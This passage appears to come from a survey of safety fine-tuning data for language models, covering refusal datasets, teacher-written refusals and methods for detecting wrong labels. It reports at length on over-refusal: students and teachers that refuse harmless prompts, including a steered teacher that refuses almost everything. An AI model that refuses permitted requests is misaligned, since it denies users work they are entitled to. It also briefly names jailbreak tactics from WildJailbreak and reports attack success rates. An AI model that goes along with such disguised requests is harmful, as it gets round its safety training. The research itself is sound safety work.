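In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) tested supervised fine-tuning on Tulu2Mix, a set of about 300,000 general instructions with some refusals. They noticed that some of the refusals decline at first and then comply, so they removed every response that matched a list of refusal keywords. Llama 2 7B's harmful compliance on HarmBench was 20.8% when trained on the original set and 59.1% when trained on the filtered one, so training on the inconsistent refusals had been much safer than training on none. Adding public safety data to the filtered set, including the chosen responses from HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF, raised the rate to 66.0%. They suspect that a response chosen only for being better than its alternative is a poor one to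 imitate. On a set of well-known role-play attacks, however, the added data reduced harmful compliance from 66.0% to 27.3%.

### The case for large sets

Jiang and colleagues built WildJailbreak because public safety data contained few disguised requests. From 16,854 real user prompts, they extracted 5,688 distinct tactics for getting round a model's safety training, such as blaming the model in advance for refusing or presenting the harm as a joke. These prompts used an average of 6.3 tactics each, compared with 1.8 in a sample from Bianchi and colleagues' data. The finished set has 262,000 examples. It pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers, and includes plain and disguised versions of both.

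They added different parts of it to the general instructions, taking about 50,000 examples of each kind.

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
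| all four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

A model trained on about 100,000 plain examples, fifty times as many as Bianchi and colleagues used at most, still complied with more than half of the disguised requests. The large number of plain examples did not make up for the lack of disguised ones. Bianchi and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Their models trained on refusals of harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on refusals of instructions.

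Dataset size also mattered. Just 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak were enough to make a model much safer, but Jiang and colleagues needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general instructions, before its responses were satisfactory more than 95% of the time on harmful and harmless requests together. These tests favour WildJailbreak because their disguised prompts came from the same process as the training data. A small set can also cover disguised requests if it is chosen for that purpose. On Li and colleagues' tests, 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, which contains such requests, protected the Llama model better against one set of attacks than all of WildJailbreak did (8.1% unsafe responses against 23.3%), though with far more over-refusal.

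Later work on Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, also suggests that safety data protect mainly against attacks like those they contain. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how closely pairs of models agree on which attack prompts succeed. For disguised prompts from WildJailbreak, the correlation was 0.85 between models trained on the same safety data and 0.39 when one model's safety data had been replaced with other safety data. For attacks written by people, it was about 0.8 in both cases. The paper attributes this difference to the replaced data, which included WildJailbreak's own training prompts. The correlations do not show which data made the models safer.

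Rare topics are a problem of simple arithmetic. If a topic makes up a share f of all harmful requests, a random set of n examples misses it entirely with probability

$$P(\text{no example}) = (1-f)^n$$

A random sample of 700 examples has a 50% chance of missing a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data. The chance falls to 9% with 2,400 examples and practically zero with 40,000. Selection for variety reduces the risk. The 1,200 harmful prompts in LIS covered 91.7% of the autoencoder features that a language model had labelled as related to safety, compared with 70.8% for a random set of the same size. But selection can only find topics that are already in the pool. Yin and colleagues chose their 700 examples from 40,000, all of which somebody had to collect and answer first, so this kind of selection reduces training time more than it reduces work on the data.

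Covering more languages multiplies the number of examples required. Ten examples for each of 14 categories of harm in 20 languages come to 2,800, before adding disguised versions of the requests. A refusal learned in one language may carry over to others, which would lower the number, but none of these comparisons includes results by language.

It is harder to establish how the leading developers balance size and selection. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues observed that the safety training data of frontier models were closed, even for models with public weights. This is why most of the evidence here comes from small open models.

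### What changes along with correctness

Each comparison changed several things at once.

| Comparison | Main differences between the sets, apart from size |
|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues: selected and random examples | kind of response, variety |
| Yin and colleagues: 700 and 40,000 examples | difficulty for the model, number of updates |
| Li and colleagues: LIS and larger sets | variety, share of harmless lookalikes, source of the responses, number of updates |
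| Guan and colleagues: filtered and original pairs | contrast between the two responses, number of updates |

Any of these differences could produce the result even if every label were correct. For example, Yin and colleagues' method picks the prompts on which a model loses its tendency to refuse, whether or not the other examples are correct. The same problem affects STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which GPT-4o selected by score.

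Removing examples because of their measured effect on safety can also give different results from removing examples that look bad. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces losses of safety to individual training examples and removes them. In a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, attacks that optimise a string of characters succeeded 37.0% of the time after this removal, down from 47.7%. The rate was 47.3% after removing examples that a judge model had flagged, and 52.0% after removing examples at random. The judge evidently could not recognise the examples that reduced safety, so a filter that improves safety does not necessarily work by finding errors.

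The effect of wrong labels probably also depends on the size of the dataset. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a topic with one example has a 10% chance of having only a wrong label. With 11 examples, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03%. A small set therefore needs cleaner labels than a large one, at least when errors are independent. Adding examples doesn't reduce the risk in this way when errors cluster by topic, or when a model samples its replies and so reproduces the error rate.

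### An experiment that would separate them

A better design would test both clean and noisy labels in small and large sets. It could start with 20,000 harmful and harmless prompts, each with a verified correct response and a wrong one. The small set would be a random 1,000 of these prompts with the same mix of topics, so that difficulty and variety within each topic stay as similar as possible. For the noisy versions, the researchers would swap in the wrong response for a random 10% of the prompts in every topic, so that the safety data has the same noise rate at both sizes, overall and within each topic. Every run would use the same general instructions.

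| Set | Safety examples | Wrong examples | Noise rate in the safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, clean | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| small, noisy | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| large, clean | 20,000 | 0 | 0% |
| large, noisy | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| large, few errors | 20,000 | 100 | 0.5% |

The fifth set tests whether the number of errors or their rate determines the damage, like the experiment proposed earlier for harmful answers. It should be as harmful as the small noisy set if the number matters, and nearly harmless if the rate does. Comparing the two clean sets would show the benefit of size when there are no errors.

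Equal compute means the same number of updates at the same batch size. With 32 safety examples per batch and 1,250 updates, a model would see the large set twice and the small one 40 times. That much repetition could lead the model to memorise errors in the small set, so the researchers should also train on every set for two epochs and check whether the ranking changes. They would need at least three random seeds per set. They should measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, sample several replies to each prompt, and report results separately for rare topics and disguised requests.

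Li and colleagues needed 0.99 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on their 2,400 examples. At that rate, training on the safety examples in 15 runs with equal compute would take about 125 GPU-hours, less than half of the 289 they estimate for one run of WildJailbreak's original recipe.

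## Experiments with refusals written by a teacher model

Developers often use one language model, the teacher, to write training responses for another, the student. Like the single grader in OpenAI's rule-based method, a single teacher is more consistent than a group of annotators but tends to repeat its mistakes across similar prompts. These mistakes will not average out if the same teacher writes more responses.

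### From prompts to a trained student

In this pipeline, a developer chooses prompts, has the teacher answer them, filters the answers, and trains the student on what remains. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning models. The researchers took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, with equal numbers of plain and disguised requests, and of harmful and harmless ones. The teacher was R1-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. It wrote five responses to each prompt, each with its reasoning, and a judge model, Llama-Guard, labelled them safe or unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, then picked one of the five at random. The finished set has 40,000 examples, about 55% of them with harmless prompts.

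Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, added a written policy and a much stricter filter. They reduced 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources to 40,961 by removing near-duplicates, and GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. They gave the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, each request with the policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored each response for safety, for applying only the relevant rules and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses (5.8%) got full marks on all three. Wang and colleagues cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the most common sources and categories.

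The training examples leave out the policy, so the student has to learn its rules from the teacher's reasoning. The idea comes from deliberative alignment, a method by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. Wang and colleagues describe it as training a model to reason through the relevant safety policy before it answers, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. STAR-1 uses only the supervised stage, with public prompts in place of OpenAI's private data.

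### Copying, matching and correcting

SafeChain and STAR-1 train the student to copy the teacher's text. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, write the loss for this as

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_T}\big[\varphi(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here p_T is the teacher's distribution of responses, p_θ is the student's, and φ is 1 if the filter accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Apart from the filter, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

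A student can also learn to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, known as soft labels. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* uses this loss for refusals:

$$L_{\text{match}} = \tau^2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T^{\tau}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta^{\tau}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The temperature τ flattens both distributions so that unlikely tokens have more influence, and the factor τ² offsets the smaller gradients that this causes.

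In the remaining method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position in it:

$$L_{\text{correct}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

If the student starts to answer a harmful request, the teacher can correct it at that point. Copied refusals offer no such practice.

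Suppose a teacher refuses a certain kind of harmful request 97% of the time. Without a filter, about three in 100 copied responses will comply, at random. Soft labels remove this randomness by giving the student the same 97% refusal probability on every example. But they don't correct the teacher's systematic errors. If the teacher refuses a harmless question 97% of the time, soft labels train the student to do the same.

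### Why a teacher's errors do not average out

The case for using a single teacher is strongest where people honestly disagree. In the earlier example, separate panels of three honest annotators gave near-identical examples opposite labels 38% of the time. A perfectly consistent teacher would never do so. When the policy changes, a developer can also rerun the teacher on every prompt instead of relabelling only some of the old examples.

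The argument against teacher-written refusals is that consistent errors are harder for correct labels to outweigh. Suppose a dataset covers 50 topics with 40 prompts each. If annotators mislabel 20% of the prompts at random, the chance that most labels in a given topic are wrong is about one in 200,000. A teacher that misreads ten topics also has a 20% error rate, but it mislabels every prompt in those topics, which is an extreme form of instance-dependent noise.

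Using several teachers brings back inconsistent refusals. If one teacher refuses a kind of request that another answers, and the developer divides the prompts between them at random, about half of the near-identical pairs of such requests will get conflicting decisions. Having the teachers vote on each prompt would restore consistency, but would leave any errors that most of them share.

Filtering helps less than one might expect on the topics where the teacher is worst. Let u be the share of the teacher's responses on a topic that wrongly comply, m the share of those that the judge misses, and f the share of correct refusals that it rejects. The local noise rate after filtering is

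$$r = \frac{u\,m}{u\,m + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

The table assumes that m and f are both 10% and that the judge's errors are independent. The 10% figure is close to the performance of Llama-Guard, which agreed with human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses in a test by Jiang and colleagues.

| Wrong responses from the teacher | Wrong examples after filtering | Prompts kept if one response must pass | Prompts kept if five must pass |
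|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 86% | 47% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 50% | 18% | 0.02% |

In this calculation, SafeChain's rule of five safe responses doesn't change the share of wrong examples, but it removes almost every prompt on the worst topic, so the teacher's error becomes a gap in the training data. Lee and colleagues saw how much such gaps can hurt training when they had Qwen3-8B write its own training data under the same rule. Their safety score averages three harmful compliance rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. It rose from 19.6% to 21.3% after training. The rule had mostly kept prompts that the model already handled safely.

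Like the safety audits, a filter such as Llama-Guard also misses wrongful refusals, because they contain nothing harmful.

### Results for SafeChain and STAR-1

Jiang and colleagues compared two teachers on the same 40,000 prompts. They trained two small reasoning models on responses from either R1-70B or GPT-3.5.

| Student | Source of responses | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on WildJailbreak | Coding score (LiveCodeBench) |
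|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | before training | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| | R1-70B | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| R1-8B | before training | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| | R1-70B | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |

Safety differed greatly between models trained on different teachers' responses to the same prompts. But the responses also differed in format, because GPT-3.5's contain no long reasoning. The format may also affect the measurement, because a model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to produce something unsafe. When DeepSeek's R1 models were tested on StrongREJECT, 22.4% of their responses had unsafe reasoning but a safe final answer.

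STAR-1 made students safer than SafeChain did. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on each set separately, and its average rate of safe responses rose from 45.4% to 93.3% with STAR-1 and to 70.6% with SafeChain. They credit STAR-1's policy-based reasoning and strict filter. But the sets also used different teachers, and STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, while more than half of SafeChain is harmless.

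Comparing different parts of STAR-1's own pool is fairer, because the teacher and the policy stay the same. When trained on 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had given middling scores, the same student was safe on 83.9% of prompts, 9.4 percentage points lower than with the best examples. For a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the gap was 14.3 points. This suggests that flawed teacher responses matter, but a low score could reflect irrelevant rules or poor logic as well as an unsafe decision.

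Strict filtering did not prevent over-refusal. Two student models trained on STAR-1 answered only 68.9% of the safe XSTest prompts on average. Adding harmless variants of the training requests, with answers from the same teacher, raised this to 78.1% but lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 94.0% to 90.3%. The lack of harmless examples therefore explains part of the over-refusal, whether or not any refusals in the training data were wrong.

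The teacher's reasoning suits some students better than others. Trained without it, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning student was safe on only 79.2% of prompts. A Qwen model of the same size that does not reason before answering was safe on 97.5% of prompts when trained without the teacher's reasoning and 93.8% when trained with it.

### The teacher's text and the student's own

Training on another model's text can also harm abilities unrelated to safety. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that the cause is the mismatch between that text and what the student itself would write. To test this, they had the student rephrase the reasoning and answers in three safety datasets before training it on them. If a rephrased passage ran too long or commented on the task, they used the original instead.

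The student was s1.1-7B, a reasoning model that averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and was safe on 38.3% of harmful prompts before training.

| Safety data | Reasoning accuracy, original text | Reasoning accuracy, rephrased | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
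| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rephrasing recovered much of the lost reasoning ability, with little or no loss of safety. The gain was largest for DirectRefusal, which pairs every refusal with the same short piece of reasoning, and smallest for STAR-1, which already contains detailed reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from replacing a fixed text with longer and more varied reasoning, whoever writes it, and not only from reducing the mismatch. Rephrasing also keeps the teacher's decisions, including any wrongful refusals.

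Lee and colleagues dispensed with the outside teacher. Their method, ThinkSafe, adds an instruction to each harmful prompt saying that it is harmful and that the student should refuse. The student answers harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama-Guard removes unsafe responses, and the student then trains on the rest with the instruction left out. Lee and colleagues justify this with an identity for any distribution r that contains only responses the filter accepts:

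$$D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

Here p is the student's distribution before training, α is the probability that the filter accepts one of the student's responses, and p⁺ is the student's distribution over accepted responses. If the filter accepts half of them, the first term is 0.69 for every possible source of training text. The second term is zero only if the text follows p⁺, so using an outside teacher usually increases the total distance. The instruction to refuse also increases it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this distance does not by itself determine how well the trained student performs.

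ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance on HarmBench from 35.1% to 9.1%, while the model's average reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. Lee and colleagues then tested outside teachers of about the same size as the student by having Qwen3-1.7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model write training data for each other. The DeepSeek model's safety score improved by 14.3 points, but both models got worse at reasoning, with Qwen3-1.7B losing 22.6 points.

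Outside text is not always harmful, though. SafeChain and STAR-1 both raised Qwen3-8B's reasoning score by about as much as ThinkSafe did. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, STAR-1 scored better than ThinkSafe on safety (13.6% against 19.1%, where lower is better) but worse on reasoning (64.5% against 67.6%).

A student that writes its own refusals can still learn to refuse harmless prompts. ThinkSafe relies on prompts already sorted into harmful and harmless. If a harmless prompt is labeled harmful, the student receives an instruction to refuse it, and the safety filter accepts the refusal.

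Self-written data can also have gaps. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero et al., 2026) used a similar method to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering other political questions. After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 harmful prompts (19.88%) had no acceptable refusal. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this number to 79. Training on the resulting set of refusals raised the refusal rate for political manipulation requests from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised the refusal rate for safe XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%.

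Harmless examples reduced this over-refusal, and the reduction was larger when the model wrote the answers itself. With about 5,000 harmless examples from SafeChain, a model trained on refusals from single attempts refused 15.2% of safe XSTest prompts. When Qwen3-8B answered nearly the same prompts itself, the rate was 5.2%. With another version of the refusal data, the corresponding rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. López-Ávila and colleagues used a judge to check the self-written answers but not the SafeChain ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

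The result is surprising because the student was not trained to copy either set of harmless answers. For these examples, the loss kept the student's token probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of itself, and the text only determined the positions at which the loss compared the two. The comparison may protect the student better on text it would write itself, since those are the positions it reaches in use.

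Adding about 5,000 borderline but harmless political prompts, each derived from a harmful one, also reduced wrongful refusals of similar test prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of their harmful counterparts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%.

### Soft labels and filtering by the teacher

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* studies a service that fine-tunes a model on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. The teacher provides soft refusal labels for a separate set of safety prompts and removes customers' prompts whose activations point in its refusal direction.

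When 10% of the customer data contained harmful answers, soft labels alone did not improve safety. The share of harmful responses was 2.0% with neither method, 2.2% with soft labels, 0.6% with filtering and 0.5% with both. Using both also gave the best accuracy on the customer's mathematics task, 49.0%, compared with 46.5% for filtering alone. Soft labels made the gradients for safety and for the customer's task conflict less often, which may explain the gain.

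The filter's error rate varied widely by type of prompt. It caught at least 99.9% of harmful prompts in every test, and it wrongly removed only 0.1% of news articles and 2.3% of mathematics problems, but 23% of harmless general instructions. The student therefore loses examples of requests it should answer, probably including those that most resemble harmful ones, although these removals add no wrong labels to the data.

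### Do students inherit the teacher's errors?

R1-70B, the teacher model for SafeChain, gave unsafe responses to 44.7% of StrongREJECT prompts in a test by Jiang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues later trained other student models on the SafeChain and STAR-1 data and measured how often they complied with StrongREJECT prompts.

| Student | Before training | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
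| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% | 72.8% | 38.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% | 57.5% | 7.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% | 41.2% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 39.0% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| R1-7B | 63.6% | 54.6% | 47.9% | 41.9% |
| R1-8B | 54.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% | 26.5% |

After training on SafeChain, four of the six students moved closer to the teacher's 44.7%. The two larger Qwen models became far less safe, while the two DeepSeek models became somewhat safer. The students seem to have acquired the teacher's weakness even though the filter had removed every response it classified as unsafe.

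Another possible explanation is that more than half of the SafeChain examples answer harmless requests, and training on harmless answers can weaken refusal by itself. Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance also changed much less on two other benchmarks, rising from 35.1% to 41.2% on HarmBench and falling from 38.4% to 36.4% on WildJailbreak. In addition, the teacher and student could have similar average error rates without failing on the same prompts. If each fails on 45% of prompts, both fail on about 20% when their errors are independent, and on 45% when the student inherits every error and adds none. A direct measurement would compare the student's error rates on prompts the teacher gets wrong and prompts it gets right, before and after training.

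A student can also be safer than its teacher. DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe responses to 15.3% of StrongREJECT prompts when its instructions did not include a policy. Four of the six students trained on its filtered, policy-guided responses had lower rates.

The clearest measurement of inherited over-refusal comes from Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, whose teacher refused almost everything. They made it by adding a refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the student. When someone asked who Larry Page is, one such teacher declined to give guidance on hacking or fraud. The student wrote eight responses to each of only 100 harmful prompts, and the teacher corrected them through a shortened version of the on-policy loss:

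$$L_t = \sum_{v\in S} p_\theta(v)\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The set S contains the 50 tokens that the added direction most often promotes, such as "Sorry" and "illegal". At a single position, this loss is lowest when the student assigns each of these tokens 1/e (about 37%) of the teacher's probability, so even perfect training would not reproduce the teacher.

Li and colleagues tested four models on 805 harmless instructions and counted refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. The last two columns give average harmful compliance on seven benchmarks.

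| Model | Harmless refused, before | Harmless refused, teacher | Harmless refused, student | Harmful compliance, before | Harmful compliance, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.2% | 96.3% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.4% | 94.9% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% | 100.0% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.6% | 99.9% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

None of the students picked up the teacher's habit of refusing harmless requests. For the Llama models this means little, because they hardly learned the teacher's safe behavior either. The Qwen models are better evidence because their harmful compliance fell by about two-thirds, while their refusals of harmless instructions rose only from 18 to 32 and from 11 to 22 out of 805.

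The likely reason is that the students never trained on the teacher's reaction to a harmless prompt. A teacher's errors do less damage if the developer uses the teacher only on prompts it handles correctly, but the developer has to know which prompts those are. The 805 instructions are also mostly ordinary requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, so borderline prompts would be a harder test.

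## Tests of noisy-label methods

Some noisy-label methods search for wrong examples so that a developer can remove or correct them. Others change the training loss so that wrong examples affect the model less. Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for classifiers, and most tests measure how well a classifier works after cleaning, not how often an assistant refuses. Several methods find errors much better than chance, but they work best when errors are scattered, and errors in refusal data tend to cluster.

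### Turning a response into a label

Demonstrations have free-text responses instead of labels, so before using most detection methods, a developer has to reduce each response to a decision, usually refuse, comply or partly comply. The detector then predicts the decision from the prompt alone, and a mismatch between the predicted and recorded decisions suggests an error. If the detector could also read the response, it would recognise phrases such as "I'm sorry" and its predictions would match every recorded decision, including the wrong ones, so it would miss the errors.

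The first step, identifying refusals, can introduce many errors. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) found refusals by searching for typical phrases and then using a small language model to judge the full reply. A later check of 218,901 replies that the model had labeled as refusals flagged 36.5% as probably something else. Human annotators agreed with 123 of the 138 flags they reviewed. The mistakes mattered most for one model that often wrote long, hedged, off-topic replies. If a developer used such a judge to label a dataset, rambling answers to harmless questions would look like wrongful refusals.

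Developers also need a rule for partial replies. They can treat these replies as a third kind of decision or, if the method accepts fractional labels, count each one as half a refusal.

### Confident learning

Confident learning, a method by Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, estimates how many labels are wrong before flagging any. The developer splits the data into parts and, for each part, trains a classifier on the others to predict the labels in that part. The threshold for a confident refusal is the average predicted probability of refusal among examples labeled as refusals, and the threshold for answers is set the same way. Using separate thresholds allows for a classifier that is generally less certain about one decision than the other.

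Suppose a dataset has 300 refusals and 700 answers, and the thresholds are 0.80 for refusals and 0.90 for answers.

| Decision in the data | Confident prediction: refuse | Confident prediction: answer | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refusal | 216 | 24 | 60 | 300 |
| answer | 32 | 608 | 60 | 700 |

Of the 240 refusals with a confident prediction, 24 (10%) look wrong, which suggests 30 wrongful refusals among all 300. Of the 640 answers with a confident prediction, 32 (5%) look wrong, which suggests 35 wrong answers among all 700. The method then flags the 30 refusals and 35 answers that fit the predictions worst.

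The counts also give the two noise rates from the theory section. An estimated 270 + 35 = 305 prompts should have refusals. The share of harmful prompts with answers in the data is therefore a = 35/305, or 11.5%, and the share of harmless prompts with refusals is b = 30/695, or 4.3%.

Researchers still often compare other methods with confident learning. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), for example, tests it on three Russian-language datasets. But simpler methods have mostly done better than confident learning.

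### Comparison with similar examples

The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues used for their audit needs no classifier. A ready-made language model turns each text into a vector, and the algorithm counts the labels of the texts with the closest vectors. An example's score is the cosine similarity between its own label and the neighbours' shares of each label. If a refusal has ten neighbours, one with a refusal and nine with answers, its score is

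$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.9^2}} \approx 0.11$$

With seven refusals and three answers among the neighbours, the score would be 0.92. Low scores suggest errors.

Disagreement between neighbours can also be used to estimate how many labels to flag. Suppose two neighbours should have the same label, and each label is independently wrong with probability r. The labels then differ with probability 2r(1 − r), so if 18% of neighbouring pairs differ, r is 10%, assuming that most labels are right (90% fits equally well). Zhu and colleagues extend this to groups of three neighbours, which lets them estimate a separate error rate for each type of label. The calculation fails if one annotator mislabels both neighbours in the same way, because the labels then agree and the estimate is too low.

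Zhu and colleagues measured the benefit of cleaning by training two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to classify conversations as harmful or harmless. The table gives accuracy on the fairest of their tests, which uses only conversations whose original and corrected labels agree.

| Dataset | BERT, original labels | BERT, corrected labels | GPT-2, original labels | GPT-2, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
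| BeaverTails | 91.6% | 92.1% | 90.3% | 91.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.2% | 91.3% | 91.6% | 92.4% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | 82.1% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 84.4% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 48.0% | 63.2% | 52.2% | 61.5% |

The gains are about one percentage point or less, except on the Harmless data. The large gain there is unsurprising, because splitting the preference pairs had left the original labels with no information about harm. Zhu and colleagues also report gains of three to five points for BERT on the other three datasets, but they tested one model on the original labels and the other on corrected labels, so the scores are not directly comparable.

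The algorithm also flagged 5.4% of the intact preference pairs in the Harmless data. A Llama 2 model trained to pick the more harmful conversation was right on 72.2% of the agreed pairs after correction, up from 70.2%. The correction could slightly improve a reward model, but the experiment does not show how an assistant trained on the corrected pairs would behave.

### Ranking by held-out loss

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) tried a simpler approach in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned a pre-trained language model on each task, then ranked examples it had not trained on by their loss, which is high when the model assigns a low probability to the example's label.

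The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve. It is 1 if every wrong label ranks above every correct one, and about equal to the share of wrong labels if the order is random.

| Data | Errors | Confident learning | Held-out loss, one model | Held-out loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | natural | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon reviews | natural | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
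| Recon legal documents | non-expert labels | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 5%, from dissenting annotators | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP parts of speech | 5%, from dissenting annotators | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP parts of speech | 20%, from crowd majorities | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Confident learning was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it relied on weaker models. When Chong and colleagues applied it to the predictions of their own three models, its scores on the last four rows were within 0.01 of those for loss alone. Most of the advantage of loss alone therefore came from the better language model, and the extra calculations in confident learning added almost nothing.

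Human errors were harder to find than random flips because their losses overlapped with those of correct labels, whereas random flips had distinctly high losses. Chong and colleagues attribute this to human errors depending on the text, which lets a model learn them as if they were a real pattern. Randomly flipping up to 20% of the labels hardly reduced a trained model's true accuracy, but human errors reduced it steadily. With the same human errors in the test labels, accuracy even seemed to improve. These results qualify Rolnick and colleagues' finding that classifiers tolerate massive random noise, and suggest that a detector tested on random flips will do worse on annotators' real mistakes.

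### Training dynamics

Held-out loss requires several rounds of training, because each example must be scored by a model that did not train on it and so could not have memorised its label. Training-dynamics methods avoid the extra rounds by recording predictions while the model is still learning. One of them, the area under the margin, subtracts the model's highest score for any other label from its score for the given label and averages the result over training. Wrong labels tend to have low margins because a network usually learns the majority pattern before it memorises exceptions.

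Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *DONKII*, adapted such scores to free text, which removes the need for a refuse-or-comply label. Besides a version of the margin and average perplexity, they used the average and the lowest probability of the response's tokens:

$$P_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}p_{e,l}, \qquad P_{\text{min}} = -\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\min_{l}\,p_{e,l}$$

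Here p_{e,l} is the probability of token l in training epoch e, E is the number of epochs and L is the length of the response. The minus signs make higher values more suspicious.

In refusal data, the lowest token probability can reveal a wrong answer that the average does not. Suppose a wrong answer to a harmful request has 100 tokens. The first token, which largely decides whether the model refuses, has a probability of 0.02, and each of the others has 0.80. The average is 0.792, almost the same as for an ordinary answer, but the lowest value is 0.02. However, a correct answer can also have a very low lowest value if it contains a rare name or number.

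Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the scores on three instruction datasets. They inserted errors into one and used errors that people had already corrected in the other two, including 146 from Alpaca. The results depended heavily on the choice of score and the size of the model. The errors included empty outputs, wrong arithmetic and requests that needed an image, so the results may not carry over to wrong refusal decisions. Wrongful refusals are likely to be especially difficult to detect because stock refusals are easy to predict. The refusals in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* had lower perplexity than the answers they replaced.

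### Finding errors and improving the model

Goswami and colleagues compared four detectors on several kinds of data, adding errors to up to 40% of the labels. They removed the flagged examples and trained classifiers on the rest. The fourth detector, CINCER, uses a model's confidence to find suspicious labels and shows a conflicting example for each. The table gives results for their two text datasets when the chance of an error depended on the text. All figures are weighted F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall.

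| Detector | Finding errors: film reviews | Finding errors: hate-speech tweets | Trained classifier: film reviews | Trained classifier: hate-speech tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cleaning | | | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| nearest neighbours | 74.5 | 73.2 | 64.5 | 63.1 |
| CINCER | 70.2 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 71.7 |
| area under the margin | 69.7 | 69.6 | 62.3 | 69.4 |
| confident learning | 56.4 | 62.4 | 64.4 | 71.5 |

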